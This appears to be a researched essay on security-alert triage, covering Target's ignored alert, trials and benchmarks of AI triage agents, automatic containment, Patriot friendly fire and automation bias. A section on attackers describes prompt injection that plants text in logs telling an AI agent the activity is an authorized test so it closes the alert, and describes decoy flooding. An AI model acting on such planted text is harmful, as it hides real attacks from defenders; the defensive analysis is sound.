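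Banker & Tradesman's *Target Missed Early Alert of Credit Card Data Breach* reports that Target's first-line analysts in Bangalore saw the alerts and notified the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought Minneapolis might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. They didn't say how many other alerts the team was handling, so overload is a plausible explanation but not an established one. The Star Tribune noted that the account of the ignored warnings, first published by Bloomberg Businessweek, relied mostly on unnamed sources.

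Faster first-tier triage would therefore not have prevented the theft at Target, because the delay came after escalation. A more detailed report might have helped, since FireEye's software had reportedly decoded the addresses of the servers that would receive the data. An alert that began with those addresses would have been harder to dismiss than one called "malware.binary".

Unlike most ransomware gangs, these attackers worked during business hours, sending the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Central time, presumably so that it would blend into the traffic of a busy shopping day.

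### How a machine sorts the queue

Older triage software ranks or groups alerts using patterns learned from past data. One research system, NoDoze, scores an alert by comparing the chain of events behind it with past activity on the network. Another, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge them together. These programs always process evidence in the same way and don't gather more when it is inconclusive.

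Systems built on large language models look for evidence beyond the alert itself. Suppose the alert is for a login from Portugal by an accounts clerk in Ohio. An agent, meaning a language model that can use other software, might search her earlier logins, find that the same laptop was used in Lisbon the day before, and look up whether she has booked leave. It then writes a verdict with its reasons, which a person can check. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) splits the work among several agents. One examines the sequence of activity, others query outside systems for evidence, and another weighs the findings and decides.

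Suppose a SOC gets 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, and its analysts can review 200. If they choose at random, they will find two real ones on average. If an AI system reads all 1,000 first, passing on 95% of the real alerts and closing 90% of the harmless ones, it leaves an average of 9.5 real alerts and 99 harmless ones. The analysts can review all of these, about 109 in total, and have time for 91 more.

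The comparison slightly overstates the AI system's advantage, since no SOC chooses alerts at random. Analysts who started with the alerts marked most severe might find five of the ten real alerts. A system that missed 40% of real alerts would still send them six, so even a mediocre system could improve on a team that leaves most of its queue unread.

### Trials and benchmarks

Microsoft ran a randomized trial of its own AI agent for sorting suspicious emails that employees report (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*). The 167 security analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it classified as malicious listed first. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it. Bono then calculated what would happen if the agent closed every email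 it classified as harmless and people saw only the rest, as in the actual product.

Analysts working with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, of which 11 were malicious, so an analyst who saw only the emails it passed on had about an eighth as many to read. If the agent were right 80% of the time and 20% of the emails were malicious, the gain would fall to 3.1 times. In both cases, more than four-fifths of the gain came from reading fewer emails rather than from the agent's explanations.

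Bono concludes that the gain comes without any loss of protection, but the data don't support a claim that strong. Analysts using the less accurate agent caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for those working alone. After adjustment for experience, the difference shrank to four percentage points and was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a real loss.

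Bono planted mistakes in the agent's output to see how people would treat them. When the agent wrongly labeled a malicious email harmless, 46% of the analysts who saw the label missed the threat, compared with 17% of those without the agent. He takes this as a reason to let the agent close emails it labels harmless without review, since people tend to agree with it anyway. But analysts who don't know the agent's verdict catch five in six of the malicious emails it mislabels, so a SOC could instead mix a few closed emails, unlabeled, into the ordinary queue.

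The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, ran a second randomized trial, with 148 participants, of a product from Dropzone AI. The alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that people using the product finished their investigations 45% to 61% faster. In one of the two simulated cases, their accuracy was 85%, compared with 63% for people without the product, according to the alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*. Dropzone supported the project as a member of the association but did not influence its content, IT Brief UK reports. Because every participant started with an alert worth investigating, the trial did not test how well the product picks out such alerts from a large number.

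The most detailed academic test of AI alert triage is *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replayed four days of recorded computer activity, including an attack, through a working SIEM. They gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them connected with the attack, one at a time to agents that had to search the records and decide whether to escalate. The agents followed five common designs, such as searching in several steps or reviewing their own answers. The best design missed 40% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70%.

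When the agents' searches found nothing, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of the attack alerts, treating an empty result as evidence that nothing had happened. Israeli commanders similarly took silence as reassurance in 1973 and 2023. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 correct ones wrong.

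Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA, which divides the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third argues against the proposal, and a fourth acts as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can send the others back to look for more. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, so only about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts reached an analyst.

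That result is less impressive than it looks. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A SOC that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught two more attack alerts than AIDA, with no false alarms. Nobody could have known to do this without seeing the answers, but the test still gives little evidence about attacks of other kinds. The researchers also designed AIDA after studying failures on the same alerts.

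The failure of the five ordinary designs also calls for caution, because nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning, in which an attacker tries many web addresses to see what is there. Attackers scan public websites all the time, and many human analysts would close such an alert as a failed attempt, so some of the agents' "misses" may have been sensible decisions. The agents' tendency to take an empty search result to mean there was no attack is more worrying, because it would be just as harmful in a serious attack.

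Smaller tests can be nearly worthless. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes a triage agent that scored perfectly on six invented alerts, while a simple set of rules found 75% of the threats among them, a difference of one alert.

### AI in working SOCs

In practice, SOC analysts have mostly used language models for modest tasks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), whose researchers built an AI assistant while working as analysts in a SOC, cites a study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to a language model over ten months, or about seven a month each. They used it mainly to interpret technical records and improve their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Another study it cites tested AI-written incident summaries with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the model wrote without human help often omitted critical details or contained factual errors.

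Practitioners who have used these tools are wary of giving them more responsibility. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 of them at 17 organizations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most liked language models for writing reports and summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analyzing incidents. As they handed over more work, they worried less about false positives and more about missed attacks. They still expected to adopt the tools because they saw their competitors doing so. Some of the interviews are more than a year and a half old, and the models have improved a great deal since then.

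Adoption figures vary with the question. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of respondents had deployed AI in their SOC, and users estimated that it cut investigation time by about a third on average. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Neither the surveys nor the trials measure how many real alerts AI has wrongly closed in a live SOC, which is the figure a buyer most needs.

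### Alerts that nobody sees

That figure is hard to obtain even for a SOC that wants it. In the example with 1,000 alerts, the machine closes 891 harmless alerts a day and a real one every two days on average, so no person sees about 180 real alerts a year. If analysts used their spare time to check 91 randomly chosen closed alerts a day, they would find a real one about every 20 days. If the machine's miss rate doubled after a software update, they would need months to be sure of it.

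Missing one alert does less harm if the attack sets off several. If an attack sets off three alerts and the AI has a 5% chance of wrongly closing each one, independently of the others, it will close all three in only one attack in 8,000. But an AI's mistakes are rarely independent. Whatever leads it to close the first alert, such as an empty search or a program that looks like routine maintenance, will probably lead it to close the others too. In the worst case, where it always closes either all three or none, it misses one attack in 20.

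SOCs had blind spots before AI, partly because analysts who tire of a harmless alert often write an exception into the rule to silence it. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An AI agent that judges each alert afresh could be safer than a forgotten permanent exception, provided the SOC records what the agent closes and why.

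### Attackers who study the filter

An attacker can find out what a SOC ignores by doing something mildly suspicious, such as logging in at an odd hour from a hijacked account, and seeing whether anybody locks the account. The attacker can also buy the same triage product and test attacks against it privately. Human analysts also have habits, but these vary between people and companies. If thousands of companies use the same product, a way of evading it at one company will probably work at many others.

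The attackers at Target had already disguised their program as a legitimate product from the software company BMC. Attackers facing an AI system would have further options. An AI agent reads log entries, which contain some text that attackers write, such as user names, file names and emails. In a technique called prompt injection, they can hide an instruction in that text, for example that the activity is an authorized test and the alert should be closed. Thurner and colleagues did not ask about prompt injection, but their interviewees kept raising it, along with data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system learns from. The interviewees feared these attacks but did not report having seen them. An attacker might also delete the records an agent would search, since the agents in the benchmark tended to close an alert when they found nothing.

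Attackers can also use a cruder method, flooding the alert queue. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) reports that around the time of the Target breach, intruders at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, set off almost 60,000 alerts, which staff dismissed as false positives. The volume of alerts hid the intruders, whether or not they intended it.

Triage makes such a flood harder to produce but doesn't prevent it. The analysts in the example can handle 91 more alerts a day. If the filter passes on 10% of decoys, as it does with other harmless alerts, an attacker needs about 900 decoys a day to use up that capacity. An attacker who has studied the filter and can make half the decoys look convincing needs only about 180. Once the analysts are at capacity, each additional decoy that gets through displaces another alert, which may be real.

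Defenders may use up the capacity that AI triage frees. In Prophet Security's survey, 71% of respondents named better detection coverage as a reason to adopt AI. Better coverage usually means switching on more rules, which will bring more noise. Vectra AI's *How to reduce false positives across your detection stack* cites a 2026 survey in which 66% of false positives came from rules supplied by vendors. If the SOC in the example doubled its alerts to 2,000 a day and the new ones were all harmless, the AI would pass about 208 a day to the analysts, more than they can review.

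Extra alerts can still be worthwhile if some of them are real. Suppose the extra 1,000 include five real ones that the old rules would have missed. The AI then passes on about 213 alerts, 14 of them real, and analysts who review 200 will find 13. They are as busy as they were before the AI and leave a few alerts unread every day, but they catch 13 real ones instead of two.

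## Automating the response to a warning

To stop an intruder, an analyst must pick the right alert out of thousands, someone with authority must approve disconnecting a server, and someone must do it. Security companies now sell software that disconnects servers without human approval, and air defense units have had weapons that can fire without human approval since the 1980s. Whether a machine should act alone depends on how fast the attack moves, how often the machine is right and how much harm a mistake would do.

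### Four steps against the clock

The gap between a warning and the action taken on it is the time needed to judge the warning, authorize a response and carry it out. Suppose a ransomware gang takes over an accountant's laptop at 3 a.m. The times below, in minutes, are invented but plausible.

| Step | Analyst and manager | AI triage, manager approves | Machine acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
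| Judgment, including the queue | 35 | 2 | 2 |
| Authorization | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 19 | 4 |

AI triage removes most of the delay, and most of the remaining delay is the time it takes to wake a manager and explain the problem.

Intruders often move faster than the times in the first column. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first computer they entered to a second. CrowdStrike calculates that this "breakout time" was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds and that in one case data began to leave within four minutes. On these figures, the analyst and manager are too slow for the average intruder, AI triage is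 fast enough, and nothing in the table is fast enough for the quickest.

A defender who responds too late to stop an intruder from spreading may still save the network, because a gang that controls two machines after half an hour usually needs hours or days more to encrypt the rest. The average covers only intruders who managed to spread, and it comes from a company that sells fast responses.

Some gangs specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to another gang, which steals or encrypts the data. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This figure needs caution. The time fell mainly because the first gang now often installs the second gang's software during the original infection, which leaves little to hand over. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds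 that only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved a hand-off. An alert about a minor infection may therefore already be a sign of a ransomware gang.

Defenders are often much slower than the table assumes, since the average investigation in Prophet Security's survey took about 75 minutes. Automatic containment can't shorten an intrusion that nobody has detected. The median dwell time that Mandiant reports rose by three days in 2025, partly because of North Koreans working in IT jobs.

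In armies, too, authorization and execution can take hours, as they did on the night before the Hamas attack.

### When a machine should act alone

Let p be the precision of an alarm, D the cost of acting when the alarm is false, and L the loss that acting averts when it is real. Acting on every such alarm saves L in a share p of cases and costs D in the rest. It beats doing nothing if

p × L > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + L).

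This has the same form as the rule for launching missiles on a warning, because the defender pays only for mistakes.

Isolating a laptop from the network might cost 200 dollars in lost work if the alarm is false, and might prevent an intrusion that costs 50,000 dollars if it is real. The machine should isolate the laptop if p, the probability that the alarm is real, exceeds 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. When only 0.4% of alarms are real, it wrongly isolates 249 laptops for each one it isolates correctly, and those mistakes cost about as much as the one correct isolation saves.

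For a chemical plant, by contrast, if a needless shutdown costs 5 million dollars and a necessary one averts a loss of 10 million, automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if its precision is above 5 / 15, or 33%, meaning that more than one in three shutdowns is necessary.

These thresholds compare acting with doing nothing, but the defender can also ask a person first. Suppose the person always judges correctly, and let W be the extra damage that a real attack does during the wait. Waiting costs W when the alarm is real, and acting at once costs D when it is false, so acting at once is better if

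p > D / (D + W).

If a 15-minute wait lets an intruder do another 2,000 dollars of damage from the laptop, the machine should act without human approval when its precision exceeds 9%. If the same wait adds 500,000 dollars to the damage at the plant, the threshold is 91%. A quick and reliable human check is therefore worth having for nearly every plant shutdown, but only for the laptop alarms that are most likely to be false.

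W and D also depend on the hour. At 3 a.m., W may be close to L because nobody will look at the alarm until morning, and D is lower because the laptop's owner is asleep. A company could sensibly require approval during office hours and let the machine act without it at night, when ransomware gangs prefer to attack.

The calculation treats each alarm as a separate decision. The detector in the section on false alarms raised about 1,000 alarms a day with a precision of 1%, which is above the 0.4% threshold. The rule would therefore have the company isolate 1,000 laptops a day, at a cost of 200,000 dollars, to save about 495,000 dollars. No company could work that way. D rises with the number of laptops isolated at once, because colleagues who might have covered for an isolated laptop's owner are offline too.

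### Isolating first and asking afterwards

A mistake that staff can undo costs only the work lost until they undo it. If 200 dollars represents two hours of lost work, a help desk that releases wrongly isolated laptops within 15 minutes cuts D to 25 dollars and the required precision to 0.05%. A missile launch can't be undone, and plant shutdowns fall in between because stopping is quick but restarting is slow, as it was at Colonial Pipeline.

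Defenders therefore automate reversible actions first. These actions also reduce the need to choose between speed and human judgment, since the machine can contain an intruder at once and a person can then review the case. A milder step may be available even for the plant. If cutting the link between the plant's controls and the office network costs 50,000 dollars when the alarm is false and averts 8 million when it is real, a precision of about 0.6% is enough to justify it.

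Microsoft sells a system of this kind, called automatic attack disruption. It combines signals from laptops, accounts, email and other services into a picture of one incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then restricts them. The main actions are:

- containing a device, so that the company's other machines refuse to communicate with it
- isolating a device, which blocks most of its own traffic, for a limited time, but leaves it connected to the security services
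- disabling an account in the company's directory
- containing an account, so that protected machines refuse its logins and file requests while the account itself stays open.

Staff can undo any of these actions, and Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes releasing a device or account by clicking on it. According to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, if a laptop is switched off, the system retries an isolation order for up to three days and then stops, whereas containment works through the other machines and doesn't depend on the suspect one. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that administrators can also protect critical systems with containment tailored to the machine's role. Microsoft offers automatic containment to small firms too, which are the least likely to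 have anyone working at night.

Microsoft says that it keeps the precision of its containment actions at 99% or higher, based on its own classification of which alarms were real. It first runs new detectors in "audit mode", which records what they would have done without letting them act.

A threshold of 99% is far stricter than the rule requires. It would be the break-even point only if a wrong isolation did 99 times as much harm as a correct one prevented. Microsoft may have good reasons to be strict, since customers notice every wrongly blocked employee and can switch the feature off, and one bad detector could make the same mistake at thousands of companies. But a system that waits for 99% confidence will act later in some attacks and never in others, and Microsoft's description gives no figures for how many attacks it misses or how far intruders get before it acts.

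### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some air defense systems also have an automatic mode, in which a mistake can kill people. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, recalls in *Patriot Wars* that its automatic logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. The army at first told units not to use the automatic mode, but turned to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for people to control each step.

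During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and all three men aboard them died.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22 when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending aircraft met them. The Tornado did not answer the battery's coded radio query, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning to the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query that all coalition aircraft could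 answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider air picture.

The soldiers had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computers could keep tracking targets automatically but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. Later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer in charge at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, and the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for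 the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. The officer either didn't know or forgot under pressure that ordering the launchers to ready now authorized them to fire.

A shortage of real targets made friendly fire much more likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign, over 4,000 for each ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 flights, but 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft.

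By the precision rule, 9 correct engagements out of 11, or 82%, made firing worthwhile on average unless losing an aircraft and its crew was at least 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But the two kinds of alarm differed greatly. Nine of the ten targets classified as ballistic missiles were real, while the only one classified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. A commander who had applied the rule to each kind separately could have kept the automatic defense against ballistic missiles and required much stronger evidence for the other. Hawley's main complaint was similarly that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence it.

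The army had reason to expect trouble. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying targets, but that this information did not reach training or procedures. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that their skills in tracking other aircraft had "atrophied".

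### One update, 8.5 million crashes

On July 19, 2024, a single file from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, whereas Patriot batteries had made their mistakes one at a time. The company's sensor runs in the core of Windows, where it can monitor everything the machine does, but a fault there can crash the whole machine. To keep up with attackers, CrowdStrike sends the sensors new detection rules over the internet as data files, without changing the program itself.

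CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting error. In February 2024 the company introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. On July 19 a new rule specified what field 21 had to contain. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

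Tests had missed the error because they too accepted any value in that field. An automatic checker approved the new rule because it was written, like the rule itself, for a sensor that supplied 21 values. CrowdStrike did not release such files in stages, so it could not catch the problem on a small group of machines first.

The affected computers were under 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included many in hospitals and airlines, and they kept crashing and restarting. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of the company's Windows sensors online was just over 97% of its pre-update level on July 24 and about 99% on July 29.

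The file contained detection rules and did not order a response to any attack, so the outage is not evidence of how well machines judge warnings. It does show how automation can turn one mistake into millions. Suppose a company with 10,000 laptops wrongly isolates each of them once a year. If the mistakes are unrelated, about 27 laptops go offline each day, and a help desk can cope. If they all come from one faulty rule on one morning, the company has to stop work. Both cases have the same yearly number of mistakes and the same detector precision.

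CrowdStrike has since added staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive new rules. If it had sent the July file to 1% of the machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Such a delay leaves the other 99% without protection against a new technique for an hour. That is twice the average breakout time, but few customers are likely to encounter a brand-new technique in that hour.

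### Setting off the response on purpose

Attackers can also trigger an automatic response on purpose. Many companies lock an account for a while after several wrong passwords. If the limit is five attempts and the lock lasts 30 minutes, someone who knows only the user names of 2,000 employees can keep all of them out with 10,000 wrong guesses every half hour, fewer than six a second. Slowing down guesses from the attacker's address harms employees less than locking their accounts.

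An attacker can gain more by exploiting automatic containment. If an intruder on one laptop can make the directory server look like the source of an attack, and the system cuts that server off, nobody in the company can log in. The security staff may be locked out too, unless they keep emergency accounts that the system can't disable.

An opponent who wants to cause damage benefits directly from D. If 40% of the plant's alarms are real, then over ten alarms automatic shutdowns avert four losses of 10 million dollars and cause six needless stops at 5 million each, for a net gain of 10 million. A saboteur who can fake three more alarms turns that gain into a loss of 5 million and stops the plant three times without access to its controls.

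Defenders can exempt important machines and accounts from automatic action. Microsoft advises against it, because exemptions weaken protection against serious attacks, and an intruder who learns which machines are exempt can work on those. Defenders can also cap automatic action, for example by letting the system isolate up to 20 laptops an hour and requiring a person's approval for more. Decoys could then waste at most 4,000 dollars an hour. But an attacker could use up the allowance with decoys before the real attack, so the cap helps only if someone is on duty to take over.

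Prompt injection is more dangerous when a language model can act on its own verdict, because the planted text could make it disable the wrong accounts. CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations, though it doesn't suggest in its summary that these tools were used to respond to attacks.

### Approval in advance or case by case

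With a pre-authorized response, a person still decides which kinds of alarm justify which action, but does so beforehand instead of each time. Mandiant, in 2026 advice to public-sector organizations, argues that the 22-second hand-off makes triage at human speed "obsolete". That overstates a pattern found in 9% of cases, but the argument is sound for an alarm on a laptop at night. It also holds when too many attacks arrive at once. If ten missiles come within a minute and a crew needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, six go unanswered. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, agrees that such an attack could overwhelm people and that the system should then have more freedom.

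Those who want case-by-case approval can point to Patriot's performance in 2003, after which the Defense Science Board called for more operator oversight and control of the system's major actions. US defense policy has long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but according to Hawley nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it can mean little more than a person sitting at the console.

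Requiring approval to fire can also make the response too slow. After the F/A-18 was lost, the air force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley considers that impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before permission could, and says it effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule was never tested.

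Humans can also make the wrong decision. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Its crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile like others fired at the ships that day, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Navy investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) lists rushed training and failed equipment among the causes. The navy's summary, published by Seawaves, adds that the cruiser had trained too little with the carrier group and that nobody on board challenged the mistake forcefully enough.

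Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian attacks on Kuwait in March 2026, according to a US Central Command statement cited in Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*. All six crew members survived. One Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired at all three jets, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026). We can't tell from these cases whether people or machines err more often, because we don't know how many correct decisions the same forces made.

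Approval is most useful when the person has information that the machine lacks, as NORAD's officers did in 1979. The soldiers who fired at the Tornado had a minute to decide and no link to the wider air picture, and they had learned to trust the computer, so their approval added almost nothing to its classification. A sleepy manager whose company asks them to approve an isolation based on the machine's own summary is in much the same position. The Tornado case doesn't show how well people do when they have more time and better information.

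Conditions can change after someone approves automatic action in advance. Patriot's automatic mode suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 it operated among thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. Whoever authorizes a machine to act alone should therefore record the base rate of attacks and the consequences of error they assumed, and withdraw permission when those assumptions no longer hold.

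## People who must decide on a machine's warning

Software can isolate a laptop without human approval, but governments and companies still leave the most expensive responses to people, such as calling up reservists or shutting down a plant. Some argue that AI monitoring makes the attacker's choice of timing worthless. Others argue that the advantage survives because attackers can exploit the weaknesses of the people who receive the warnings. Still others argue that attackers gain as much from AI as defenders do, and that this leaves people less time to decide.

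### The case that timing stops mattering

A monitor that costs almost nothing to run can check almost continuously. If the price of a check in the earlier example falls from 1,000 dollars to 10 cents, the company should check every 2.4 hours instead of every ten days. An intruder then spends an average of about 72 minutes inside instead of five days, and the total cost falls from 200 dollars a day to 2 dollars.

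Automated detection should also remove attackers' reason to prefer nights and weekends. Ransomware gangs strike about three times as often per hour outside working hours, which makes sense only while companies respond more slowly then. If software notices an intruder equally fast at 3 a.m. and 3 p.m., waiting until night only gives the defender more time to find him. Cheaper detection should make attacks rarer too. In the inspection game, the theft rate settles at the guard's cost divided by the loss he prevents. If a 20-cent camera could replace a $20 guard who prevents a $200 loss, thefts would fall from 10% of nights to 0.1%.

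The guard in that game catches the thief, however, while a camera only reports him. The checking formula also leaves out the work that checks create. If one check in 100 raises a false alarm, a company that checks every ten days has a false alarm about once in three years, and one that checks every 2.4 hours has one every ten days. If a person spends 100 dollars' worth of time on each false alarm, the more frequent checks add 10 dollars a day, five times the cost of everything else in the calculation. Cheap checking is still far better in this example, but its benefits are much less certain when the response to an alarm is a mobilization.

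### Surprises that somebody saw coming

Defenders saw warning signs before several famous surprise attacks. Radar operators tracked the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, Target's software raised an alarm before the stolen card data left its network, and Israeli commanders spent part of the night before the 2023 attack discussing what Hamas was doing. A faster monitor would have warned the same people, and they would have held the same beliefs.

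These cases may overstate how often people are the weak point. Inquiries look for signs that somebody recorded and ignored, and attacks that good monitoring stopped don't become famous. Four of the 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing center did not appear in its network alerts, so staff had no alert to misjudge. The detection at Pearl Harbor was also partly luck. The radar station was due to close at 7:00, but the operators left it running while they waited for a truck to take them to breakfast.

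Better monitoring might also improve judgment. Before the Hamas attack in 2023, no Israeli officer had all the signs of it, and software that read everything could have shown them together.

A machine's warning would have helped less in 1973, when the Israeli chief of staff's worst mistake was probably misjudging the strength of his own line. Watching the Egyptian army more closely would not have corrected that.

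### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation complacency means checking a machine's work less carefully because it is usually right. Automation bias is the closely related tendency to rely on a machine's output over other evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error that follow. People make errors of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem it did not flag.

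Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues published the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers steered a marker and managed fuel in a simulated cockpit while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%. The difference disappeared when volunteers had only the gauges to watch. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from dividing attention between tasks, as most security analysts do.

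In 1999 Linda Skitka and her colleagues tested how people respond when a computer misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Students flew a simple flight simulator, some with a computer that prompted them when something needed a response. The students knew that the gauges showed the same events and were always right. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

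Recent studies find similar lapses in people who review the work of AI. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent while sensors recorded their gaze and heart rate. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden fault that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while remaining highly confident. They missed them because they either ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault or saw evidence of it and misread it.

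In interviews before the experiment, a regular user of AI said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". A security analyst rarely gets such a jolt, because an alert the AI closes wrongly looks the same as one it closes correctly.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favorably.

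The size of the bias varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI suggestion and could then switch. The rate of switching to a wrong suggestion was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, far below the 65% in Skitka's experiment. But this design measures only errors of commission, not the errors of omission that occur when a monitor gives no warning during an attack. The closest recent test for security work is Microsoft's email trial, in which a wrong "harmless" label made analysts nearly three times as likely to miss a threat.

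Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Most of the nine used online workers or unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. *Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signallers, found that how often they intervened depended more on how well they understood the automation than on how reliable they thought it was.

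The laboratory figures therefore probably exaggerate how often a trained analyst would follow bad advice. It is less clear that expertise protects against silent errors, because analysts seldom learn of attacks their software missed.

### Supervising a monitor that is nearly always right

People who supervise an AI monitor watch for its mistakes, which become rarer as it improves. They have the same problem as Mackworth's volunteers, but with a much rarer signal. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on aviation and other automated work, notes that people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

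In the example with 1,000 alerts a day, the AI wrongly closes a real alert every two days, or about one in 1,800 of those it closes. If its miss rate fell from 5% to 1%, the supervisor would be looking for one wrongly closed alert in about 8,900. People doing search tasks in laboratories already do badly when the target appears in one of every 100 cases.

A dull job may cause lapses even when the machine is less reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* describes an experiment in which 16 volunteers supervised automation of varying reliability. The researchers expected the volunteers' minds to wander more when the automation was more reliable, but found no such link. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

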